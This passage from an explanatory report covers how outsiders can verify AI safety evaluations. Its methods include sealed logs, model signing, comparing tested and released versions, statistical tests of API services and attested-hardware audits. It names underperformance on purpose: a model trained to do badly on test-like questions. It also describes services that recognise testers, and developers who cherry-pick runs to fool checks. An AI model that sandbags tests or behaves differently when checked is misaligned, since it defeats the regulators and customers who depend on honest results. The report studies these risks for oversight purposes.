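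Merkle trees could also fix a weakness in the European Code, which lets providers draw the five random samples themselves. If a provider built a tree from all 200 answers and put the root in its Model Report, the AI Office could pick the five attempt numbers instead. The provider would have to produce exactly those answers, each with up to eight hashes as proof, so it could not select convenient ones. However, it could still choose which run to seal.

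### OpenSSF Model Signing and Sigstore

Developers can use an existing specification for manifests, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). An OMS signature file lists every file in a bundle with its hash, and one digital signature covers the whole list. The signature is in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. A bundle can include weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers (files that define how a model splits text into pieces). A tester could probably add the system prompt, scoring code and log too.

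OMS, by contrast, is mainly meant to protect people who use models that someone else trained. They can't tell whether an attacker has tampered with a model by inspecting its weights (Google, 2025), but a signature lets them check that their copy matches the one the signer released. The specification has a place for notes about a particular field of use. These could include the number of attempts or the state of the safeguards, but OpenSSF lists support for such notes as a future feature.

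Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced the first full version of the software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025). Signers can use their own keys, certificates they issue themselves, or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account, such as a work email account, and receives a short-lived certificate that links the account to the signature. Sigstore then records the signature in Rekor, its public transparency log.

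According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, anyone who checks such a signature has to specify whose signature they expect. The check therefore fails if a stranger signed the files, but it can't show whether the right person signed carelessly. For example, an engineer's account could sign the biology manifest within seconds of the run, before anyone had read the log.

It is unclear how many AI developers were using OMS in 2026. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the listing for the October 2025 release, still classed the software as "alpha", an early stage of development. Public entries may be another obstacle for safety tests, because they would let competitors see when a company seals its results. A company could use a private register instead, but a regulator or another outsider would then need to keep copies of the roots.

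### Sealed errors

A seal shows that the files haven't changed since the developer sealed them. It doesn't show that they were true, so an employee could still change the twelve marks beforehand. The developer can reduce this risk by having software seal each log as soon as the run ends, with a key that the testing team can't use. It can also seal the questions and scoring code before the run, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. Evidence that the recorded computation took place requires other methods, such as attested hardware.

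An honest developer can also seal a record that is wrong. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project, on three models and compared the results with HELM's official records. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for the Pythia models contained empty answers with scores of zero, which a seal would have preserved. In the rerun, the same models gave real answers and scored low but above zero.

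The logging software can also fail to record some events. UK AISI has fixed a fault in Inspect that let an AI agent's commands run without appearing in the transcript. An agent is a model that acts through tools, so its commands are often the most important evidence of what it did. A log from before the fix could lack some of them, even if the developer sealed it immediately and never altered it.

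### Harmless changes that break a seal

Converting a log to another format also changes its hash, even if the transcripts stay the same. UK AISI has introduced a more compact format for Inspect logs and explains how to convert old ones to it. If a developer converted the biology log and deleted the original, the sealed hash would no longer match any file. The developer should keep the original for as long as anyone might want to check the seal.

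Model weights have the same problem. Saving checkpoint B in a different file format changes its hash, even if the model behaves exactly as before. Compressing B into C also changes the hash, and an inspector can't tell from the hashes alone whether the behaviour changed.

The developer can help by sealing a record of the conversion, with the hashes of both files and the version of the conversion software. If the software always produces the same output from the same input, the inspector can repeat the conversion and confirm that B produces C. A draft proposal by Sharif to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, would have developers sign both full-precision and compressed weights and link signing keys to particular running copies of a model. It is one person's proposal and not a standard.

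### Dangerous content, deletion and storage

Besides dangerous answers, a log may contain personal details, because an agent that searches the web may copy names, addresses or passwords into its transcript. A developer may therefore need to restrict access to its logs or delete parts of them. STREAM lets developers leave hazardous details out of a public report if they show those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

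Sealing works well with restricted storage, because the developer can publish a hash while keeping the log private. It can also allow some deletion. If the manifest has a separate hash for each of the 200 answers, the developer can delete one dangerous answer and keep its hash, and an inspector can still check the other 199. If a single hash covered the whole log, an inspector couldn't verify the remaining answers after one was deleted.

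A dishonest developer could use this to delete the most revealing answer and claim it was too dangerous to keep. An outside expert should therefore read the answer before the developer deletes it, and sign a note recording its score and the reason for deleting it. Personal details need another precaution, because someone could recover a phone number from its hash by trying every possible number. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to each entry before hashing it, and deleting the string along with the entry.

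Size is a weaker reason to delete logs. UK AISI says a log can reach several gigabytes. Long agent tests used to produce especially large files because Inspect stored the whole conversation again each time it called the model. If each call added one message, a 100-call conversation would take up 5,050 stored messages instead of 100. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the file better, which makes logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller.

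Suppose a large agent evaluation produces a 5-gigabyte log, and storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month. Keeping the log for the European Code's ten years would cost $12, and keeping a thousand such logs would cost $12,000. A checkpoint with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up about 2,000 gigabytes and cost $4,800 to keep for as long. Security and backup copies would add to these costs, but the developer could produce the files from which its hashes were computed.

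## When the tested version was not the released version

An evaluation log can be complete, sealed and accurate for one checkpoint while the public uses a different version. Outside testers have measured how much the version mattered for three well-known models. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, gave two versions of OpenAI's o3 the same visual puzzles. LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, ranked two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. UK AISI set two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to attack a simulated company network.

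| Model | First version tested | Result | Other version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Preview, December 2024 | 76% of puzzles, or 88% with far more computing power | Released model, April 2025 | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium effort |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Experimental chat version, April 2025 | Second place | Released weights, April 2025 | 32nd place |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First checkpoint, April 2026 | Finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts |

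### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI invited ARC Prize to help announce o3 in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, it confirmed that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

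The released model scored much lower than the preview on the same set of 100 puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists what OpenAI had changed. The released o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and other products. It could also take images as input and had less computing power available per answer. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public dataset but had not trained the released model directly on that dataset.

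Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell from the scores how much of the fall came from the weights and how much from the smaller computing budget. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the preview with the released model's settings, which only OpenAI could arrange.

The released model also had a "high" effort setting, at which it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, which would have been a score of about 30% if the missing answers had counted as wrong. ARC Prize kept both figures off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were to the easier puzzles. A company that quoted the 82% without the number of missing answers would mislead its readers, even though the results were genuine.

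A customer who bought o3 because of the preview's score would have been disappointed. The same mismatch would have been less worrying in a test for dangerous capabilities, because testing a stronger version than the public gets overstates the risk. But a developer can't assume that the tested version will be the stronger one.

### Meta's Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a score of 1417 on LMArena. The announcement, which the software developer Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, credited this score to "an experimental chat version". That version, which ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, was not the one people could download.

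LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. LMArena also changed its leaderboard policies, according to its statement in Willison (2025). By 12 April, LMArena had ranked the released weights 32nd.

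Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast interview that his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick to reach the top of the ranking. He said the released version had none of that tuning (interview excerpted in Willison, 2025).

Meta's announcement was accurate, since it mentioned an experimental version. But readers could easily mistake the score for the released version's, because the qualification was only a few words long and the two versions shared a name. LMArena could correct this impression within days because Meta had published the released version's weights. If Meta had offered Maverick only as a service, LMArena would have had to trust Meta about which version it was testing.

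### Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic deployed it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps from first exploring a network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The model could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

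Anthropic then gave UK AISI a newer checkpoint. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, even without a new release. Neither post gives a hash or version number for the checkpoints.

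Anthropic's partners were also using the newer checkpoint, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The April results therefore described an older and apparently weaker model than the one they had. A company that used the April "Cooling Tower" finding to judge the danger to a factory would have been wrong about the version it could use.

### What ten attempts can show

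The rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, because each checkpoint had only ten attempts. Together, the two checkpoints finished "The Last Ones" nine times in twenty attempts. If they were equally good and chance alone decided which nine attempts succeeded, one checkpoint would beat the other by at least three successes 37% of the time.

The results fit a wide range of success rates. The standard 95% intervals are 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one, so they overlap widely. UK AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of confirming a real rise from 30% to 60%. That would be expensive, because each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write).

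"Cooling Tower" provides some further evidence. If the first checkpoint was also given ten attempts at it and the two were equally good, all three successes would come from the newer one about 11% of the time. Combining the two simulations by a standard method gives a probability of about 10%. The newer checkpoint was probably better, but these counts don't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

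A single success shows that a model can do something. The newer checkpoint's three complete runs of "Cooling Tower" show that it can finish the simulation, whatever its exact success rate. Failures are weaker evidence, because a checkpoint that succeeds in 10% of attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. A developer shouldn't write "the model cannot do this" after ten failures.

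Testers can also learn more from each attempt by recording how far the model got. An attempt that stopped at step 31 and one that stopped at step 3 both count as failures in the success rate, but they suggest very different levels of skill. Later readers can make this comparison from a log that contains the steps, but not from a report that gives only "3 of 10".

### Early tests and repeated tests

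A developer has good reasons to start testing before the weights are final, even though testing only the final weights would prevent most mismatches. If it began long attack simulations and outside evaluations only after training, it would have to delay the release or rush the tests. Early results are also more useful, because the developer can still change the training or build stronger safeguards. In the invented example, testing checkpoint A in March gave the developer time to design its filter before release.

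Early tests become a problem when the developer treats them as final, so it has to decide which later changes are large enough to require another test. If every change required one, a developer that updated its service weekly would never finish testing. It might delay small safety fixes to avoid the work, or replace its thorough tests with quick ones. This is the main argument for a threshold, and the European Code's requirement for updates after material changes is based on the same reasoning.

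The threshold is hard to define before anyone knows how much the change mattered. Mythos Preview shows that an unchanged name is no guide. The amount of extra training isn't a reliable guide either, since a short period of training on attack code could matter more than a long one on spreadsheets. Kadadekar's results on compressed models showed that an ordinary quality check is also unreliable.

A better rule would base the amount of retesting on how close the earlier result was to the developer's limit. Checkpoint A's 46% on the biology test was four percentage points below the limit, so the developer should repeat the full test after any further training. If A had scored 5%, the developer could reasonably run a shorter check after a minor update.

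Repeating the test at its original size might not settle the matter when the result is so close. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 46% to 50%, the developer would need about 2,400 independent answers from each version, instead of 200. It could ask more questions, or it could treat a score this close to the limit as over the limit. The second option takes less work and is more cautious, though it may hold back a harmless model.

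### Comparing a service with a trusted sample

These rules depend on the developer disclosing its changes. An outsider can look for undisclosed changes by comparing the service's answers with those of a model they trust. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a widely used statistical test for this to find out whether companies hosting Meta's Llama models were running the published weights.

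The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to a trusted copy of the model (the reference) and to the service, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The test measures how different the two groups of answers are with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For each prompt:

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over all such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues had the most success with a simple version that counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

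If the service runs the same model in the same way as the reference, its answers resemble the reference's answers as much as the reference's answers resemble each other, and the three terms cancel out, apart from chance variation. If the service runs something else, answers from different groups are usually less alike than answers from the same group, and the MMD is above zero.

The tester also has to find out how large the MMD could be by chance alone. One method is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, compute the MMD, and repeat many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD as large as the actual one, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference.

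### A worked example

Suppose a tester uses a single prompt, "Name a colour", and asks for one word. The tester collects 100 answers from each side:

| Answer | Reference | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 40 |
| Blue | 30 | 30 |
| Green | 10 | 30 |

For one-word answers, k is 1 if the two words match and 0 if they don't. A pair of answers from the reference matches 45.5% of the time, a pair from the service 33.3%, and a pair with one answer from each 36%. The MMD is therefore 0.455 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.36, or about 0.068. Randomly reassigning these 200 answers to the two sides would produce a value this large only about twice in a thousand tries, so the tester can be confident that the service differs from the reference.

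With a tenth of the answers, the test would not detect the same difference in proportions. If the reference gave 6 reds, 3 blues and 1 green and the service gave 4, 3 and 3, a difference at least as large would appear in 84% of random deals.

A service can also hide a substitute by using it for only some requests. Suppose the service in the example sends one request in ten to the other model and answers the rest with the model it claims to use. Its answers would then be 58% red, 30% blue and 12% green. Each difference in frequency shrinks to a tenth of its earlier size, and the MMD shrinks to a hundredth because it depends on the squares of those differences. The tester would need roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the substitution.

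### What the test found

Real prompts produce much longer answers, which carry more information than a colour. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with answers of up to 50 tokens. They tried the test on models they had altered, for example by compressing them or adding a hidden watermark to their output. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%.

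They then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, and the test flagged 11 of them. Most of these audits cost well under a dollar. Some services were about as far from the published weights as an entirely different model would have been. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the team did not share its results with any of the companies before publication.)

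A flag doesn't show why a service differs, since the company might have compressed the model, added a watermark, made a mistake in the sampling software or replaced the model. Nor does a flag show whether the service is more dangerous. On a set of programming tasks, the MMD between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

The test can detect changes that are probably harmless. Gao and colleagues trained a small Llama model a little further on 1,000 examples, and the test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. A law requiring full retesting after any detectable change would therefore require it after almost every update that involved training. The test is better suited to checking a developer's claim that it has not changed the model.

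On the other hand, the test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32 bits per weight to 16, a common precision for running models. It was also worse at telling related models apart when it could compare only letters and not tokens. There it nearly always distinguished models from different families, but its power was about 75% for some pairs of Llama models. The invented developer's checkpoints A and B are more closely related than most such pairs.

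### Small changes and honest differences

Later researchers have mostly studied dishonest resellers, which can save money by charging for an expensive model while secretly running a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several ways of catching these resellers and found that the ones relying only on text were easy to defeat.

Compression was especially hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their compressed versions, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Ordinary benchmarks also helped little, since the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test before compression and 77.8% after. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family, and a company can change that answer with a line in the system prompt.

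A substitute model was also hard to detect when it supplied only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues drew 20% of the answers from a compressed model, and the MMD test flagged the mixture hardly more often than it would have flagged a service that used only the advertised model.

Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each token shows small changes in its weights much more clearly than comparing the text it produces. But the tester needs the weights to compute the expected probabilities, and the company has to return the probabilities from its own model, which only some services do. In March 2025, OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic returned none.

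Testers also have to allow for honest companies that run the same weights differently. They may choose another temperature, discourage repeated words or add a system prompt, often without saying so. A test that treats all of these as cheating is of little use. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to tolerate such choices. It looks at how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it:

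z = (surprise of the answer − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest settings tend to shift z for all the answers together, whereas a substitute model used occasionally produces a few answers with very high z. The test therefore adjusts the assumed temperature until the average z is close to zero, then counts the answers with a z above 3. To set the limit for that count, the tester runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 honest configurations and makes the limit high enough that they all pass.

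Mei and colleagues tried this test on 26 services that they had reason to consider honest, using 200 requests per audit. The test wrongly flagged each service in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 situations.

The exceptions all involved the previous release of the same model, the study's closest comparison to an earlier checkpoint. With short answers, the test detected this release 33% or 42% of the time, depending on the hosting company. With longer answers, the test detected one company's copy 69% of the time but almost never detected the other's, even when that copy answered a quarter of the requests. These substitutes answered only some of the requests, so a developer that replaced A with B for everyone might be easier to catch, but the study did not test that.

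A model can also fail the test because its configuration has changed, even if the model itself has not. One service that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones, although nothing suggests that it had changed the weights. Such a failure is still useful to someone checking a safety test, because a new system prompt also means that the deployed configuration is not the one that was tested.

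### Replaying the random choices

Models normally choose each token partly at random, so two runs of the same model usually produce different text. But the randomness comes from a random number generator, which repeats the same sequence if it starts from the same number, called a seed. An inspector who has the seed and the weights can predict almost exactly the text the service should have produced.

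Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, built a check on this basis. The model gives every possible next token a score. For each token, the software multiplies a random number by the temperature and adds the result to the token's score, then picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the model scores "yes" at 2.0 and "no" at 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives the random numbers −0.3 and 0.6. The totals are 1.7 and 2.1, so the software should pick "no".

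The inspector records a gap of zero if the service wrote "no" and 0.4 if it wrote "yes" instead. The inspector repeats this for every token and compares the average gap with that of honest machines.

Machines running the stated model can still produce some different outputs, because computers round numbers at each step and different chips add them in different orders. With random sampling turned off, one group of researchers still got 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of the same prompt. But rounding usually changes a token only when the top two candidates have almost equal scores. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, machines running the stated model agreed on more than 98% of tokens.

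This makes small changes much easier to see. With only 300 tokens, the check almost perfectly separated honest runs from runs with weights compressed to four bits. With 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, it could usually also detect compression of the intermediate values that a model keeps in memory, which a hash of the weights can't reveal.

The check has limits even when the inspector has everything it needs. For one larger model, the inspector could detect a small change in temperature only by using the same type of chip as the service, because differences between chip types otherwise hid the change. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the check on services that use a second, smaller model to generate text faster.

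A developer could use the check to find its own mistakes. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a fault in its service that had gone unnoticed for weeks. The fault kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in reply. The weights were correct, but the service was not behaving like the model Anthropic had tested.

The same method could in principle check an old evaluation log. If the log for the biology test contained the seeds and the exact tokens of all 200 answers, an inspector with checkpoint A could replay them. Answers from another checkpoint, or answers that an employee had rewritten, would produce large gaps. The replay wouldn't reveal whether the developer had discarded other runs, for example by running the test with five seeds and keeping only the lowest score.

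### Checking a closed model

All the tests that score answers with the claimed model need its weights. Outsiders can therefore run them on Llama and other models with published weights, but not on most of the models whose dangerous capabilities worry regulators. An authority with legal access to the weights could still run them. For example, the European Commission could load the recorded checkpoint during an evaluation and compare it with the public service.

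Outsiders without access to the weights need trusted answers to compare against. *KBF* (2026) describes a way to check a reseller against the developer's own service. The tester looks for questions at the edge of the model's knowledge that it answers consistently, even if wrongly, and asks the reseller the same questions. This can reveal that the reseller is serving a different model, but it won't reveal a change made by the developer, because both services will have changed together.

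An outside evaluator could solve this problem by collecting a reference sample during the test. While UK AISI had access to the first Mythos checkpoint, it could have stored ten answers to each of 25 harmless prompts and later compared them with the deployed service's answers. The MMD test needs only such samples, and Gao and colleagues suggest using it this way to check whether a service has changed over time.

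The evaluator would have to sample answers to harmless prompts, using the system prompt and settings that the developer meant to use at release. Answers about dangerous viruses from a model with its safeguards off would be useless for comparison, because the released service would refuse the same questions. If the developer later changed the system prompt, the test might show a difference even though the weights were the same.

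### Services that recognise the tester

A dishonest company can pass any of these tests if it knows which requests come from the tester. Cai and colleagues describe how it could compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks, then send the matching ones to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. Repeated prompts can also reveal the tester, and the MMD test depends on them.

Karvonen and colleagues warn of a similar trick, in which a company could run the correct model at temperature zero and a worse one at every other temperature. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so a tester can check a published model without knowing any seeds. But ordinary users rarely choose that setting.

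Testers are harder to recognise if they use ordinary accounts, spread their requests over time and ask the kinds of questions that customers ask. Mei and colleagues' test needs only one answer to each prompt, as does the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which compares each answer with about 100 from a local copy of the model.

An inspector with the weights could check past customer conversations instead of sending new requests. If the company stored the seeds, the inspector could pick some of last month's conversations at random, with the customers' consent, and replay them. The company would have produced those answers before it knew which ones anyone would check.

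A tester who finds no difference should also report how small a difference the test could have detected. In Mei and colleagues' hardest case with short answers, a service that secretly sent 10% of its requests to the previous release would have passed two audits out of three. A certificate reading only "no substitution detected" would have been accurate each time the service passed, even though it was substituting the older model.

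## Running the test inside attested hardware

If an employee changes an evaluation log before sealing it, the seal can't reveal the change. A test gives stronger evidence if the machine that runs it also hashes the model and the test code and signs the result before any employee can alter it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for such a test and a small prototype, both developed at the University of Cambridge.

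### What the chip signs

A trusted execution environment works like a small sealed computer with encrypted memory inside a larger one. Early versions protected a single program and had too little memory for most AI work. Newer ones from AMD, Intel and Amazon protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Amazon calls its version an enclave, a convenient short name for all of them.

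When an enclave starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and software image it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements. On request, the chip signs the measurements together with any short piece of data the enclave's software supplies. Nobody should be able to extract the signing key.

An outsider who receives such a statement first checks the signature with the chip vendor's public key, then compares the measurements with those of a software image they trust. Schnabl and colleagues want the image and its build scripts to be public, so that anyone can rebuild the image and get the same measurements. If outsiders can't do this, a valid signature shows them only that some unknown program ran in an enclave.

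The public image also matters because the measurements don't cover the weights and the test questions, which enter the enclave after it has started. The enclave's software has to hash them and pass the hashes to the chip for signing. Outsiders can check that it does this correctly by reading its source code.

### The audit, step by step

The protocol is meant for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the questions, because it could train the model on them. For the invented biology test on checkpoint A, the audit would work like this:

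1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the forty questions.
2. A fresh enclave starts from the public image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs the measurements together with the public key, which shows that the key belongs to an enclave running the expected software.
3. The developer checks this statement and encrypts checkpoint A so that only this enclave can open it. The auditor does the same with the test code and the questions.
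4. The enclave decrypts the files and runs the test in a sandbox, a further barrier that stops malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the hashing and signing.
5. The test code returns one overall result, such as 46%. The chip signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model and the test.
6. The enclave publishes the statement in a transparency log and shuts down.

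The published pseudocode differs from this description in having the chip sign only the hashes of the model and the test, while the enclave publishes the result separately. This looks like a slip, since the accompanying text describes a signature that covers the result. A working system would need that broader signature, because otherwise someone could attach a different score to a genuine statement.

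A second kind of enclave serves the model to customers. It downloads the audit statement from the transparency log and includes it in its own signed opening statement. The developer then loads the encrypted model, and the enclave hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the audited one. A customer who has checked the opening statement encrypts a question so that only this enclave can read it. The enclave returns the reply with another signed statement linking the model, question, reply and audit result. If the reply shows that the audit missed something, the customer can take that statement to a regulator.

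The hash check would also benefit honest developers because, as Schnabl and colleagues point out, it catches ordinary mistakes such as mixing up audit results or deploying the wrong version.

An enclave can also compress a model and publish a signed statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed files. In the invented example, this would prove that C came from B without an inspector having to repeat the conversion. Schnabl and colleagues would also let a developer audit the compressed version and deploy the full one, treating the audit as "a valid approximation". But the signed statement shows only how the compressed file was made, and Kadadekar's results give reason to doubt that the two versions behave alike.

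### The prototype and its price

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with four processor cores and no graphics processor. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight to fit in memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test; XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles; and ToxicChat, which checks for toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same benchmarks on ordinary processors and on a graphics processor, the latter with the uncompressed model.

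| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary machine, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary machine, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| Graphics processor, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10% compared with the same number of ordinary cores. It cost twice as much as those cores, mainly because an enclave needs a larger machine, part of which has to stay outside it. Running without a graphics processor slowed the model much more. By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for ordinary cores.

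The enclave doesn't seem to have changed the results. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences between the first three rows to random sampling. They attribute the higher MMLU score on the graphics processor to the uncompressed weights and a longer context.

The paper doesn't give a total running time, but we can estimate it from the speed. If each of the biology test's 200 answers were 300 tokens long, this small model would take about nine hours in the enclave, at a cost of roughly $3.50, compared with five minutes on the graphics processor. Long agent tests would be impractical, since generating a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave.

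### What the signed result covers

Running the test inside attested hardware provides the strongest evidence for the weights link of any method described so far. The hash comes from the file the enclave loaded, so nobody has to vouch that the testers used the right checkpoint. The signed statement also covers any configuration the test code sets, including the system prompt, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. But if the test code is secret, the public sees only its hash, and only the auditor and the regulator know how many attempts the model had per question.

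They are also the only ones who can judge whether the test was any good. A trivial test produces a signed statement just as valid as a demanding one. A developer could also train a model to do badly on questions that look like a test and well on everything else. Comparing hashes would not reveal this, because the tested and served weights would be the same. Keeping the questions secret makes such training harder, but a developer can guess what a biology test will ask.

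The protocol helps somewhat with completeness. The auditor has to encrypt the test afresh for every new enclave, so the developer can't repeat it without the auditor's knowledge. If the developer cuts the network connection when it expects a bad score and asks to start again, the auditor will know that there were two runs and only one result. Ordinary logs don't provide this independent count of runs. But the count covers only the auditor's own test. The developer can still try a similar test on its own machines first, on as many checkpoints as it likes, and submit the checkpoint that does worst.

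The design also loses the 200 answers when the enclave shuts down, because the test code returns only an overall result and an enclave has no permanent storage. If the scoring model had marked good answers as wrong, nobody could find out afterwards. The test code could avoid this by encrypting the full evaluation log for the auditor and adding the log's hash to the signed result.

The biology test's web search service and the other company's scoring model would be hard to fit into an enclave. The enclave can sign a hash of the search results it received, but it can't attest that the search service behaved normally. The other company would have to load its scoring model into the enclave as well, or the score would depend on a service that the chip can't attest.

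Customers can tell that the tested model is the one answering them only if the developer also serves it from attested hardware. If the developer serves it from ordinary machines, customers know only that some checkpoint scored 46%. Because customers encrypt their questions so that only the serving enclave can read them, the developer would have to put its filter inside the enclave.

### Graphics processors and who uses them

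Schnabl and colleagues chose ordinary processors as a common baseline. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor that many AI companies use, already supports confidential computing, the industry's term for running computations inside trusted execution environments. The researchers expect a finished system on such chips to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected use, though they haven't built one.

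In 2025, this protection was described as limited to a single H100. The standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2,000-gigabyte checkpoint with a trillion weights would need at least 25 chips. Nvidia advertises its later Blackwell chips as also protecting traffic between linked processors, which would remove this limit.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces a collaborative research paper on tools for running models inside attested hardware. The stated aim is to protect Anthropic's weights and its users' data. A developer that served its models this way would already have much of what an attestable audit requires, but it would still have to publish the signed statements and let an auditor load a test.

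It is unclear whether any frontier developer, government institute or outside auditor runs its dangerous-capability tests in attested hardware. Schnabl and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation by OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, but consider it too narrow and hard to reproduce. The practice was probably not routine before January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues still considered such audits infeasible. Reuel and colleagues list both verifiable audits and tamper-resistant hardware among the field's open problems.

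### A developer that owns the machine

The machine that runs an audit may belong to the developer, which has physical access to it, skilled engineers and a strong interest in the result. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to keep out physical attackers, but research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat this kind of protection on widely used processors.

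An owner who obtained a chip's signing key could sign statements about any number of tests that never took place, and the signatures would pass every check. The evidence would then look much stronger than the developer's word but be no more reliable.

Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that hardware attestation only moves trust to the chip vendor, whose keys and firmware everyone must rely on. Attestation also ties the audit to particular chips. According to Song, graphics-processor attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, two other kinds of AI chip. A developer that uses those chips couldn't test and serve its model on the same attested hardware.

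The simplest solution is for someone other than the developer to hold the machine. In the prototype, the enclave ran on rented hardware in Amazon's data centres, where a developer's staff couldn't have touched it. An auditor or a government institute could also own the test machine. With this arrangement, a false result is much less likely, because the developer would need the holder's help to produce one.

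But it puts the developer's weights at risk, because whoever holds the machine might be able to copy them if physical access can defeat the protection. A developer might accept this risk with a cloud company that already stores its weights, though that company may also be an investor in the developer, which would make it a less neutral witness. The risk would be harder to accept with a small audit firm. The two sides could instead put the auditor's machine in a locked room at the developer's site and guard it together. That would work for a test lasting a few days, but it would be impractical for the thousands of machines that serve a popular model.

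Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several vendors. Readers could then choose which vendor to trust, and a forger would have to break every system to make all the results agree. But the weights and questions would be less safe, because a single broken system could leak them.

Software flaws are easier to deal with than physical access. The measurements include the software image, so readers can reject statements from a version with a known flaw. But they can't tell from a statement whether someone has tampered with the hardware.

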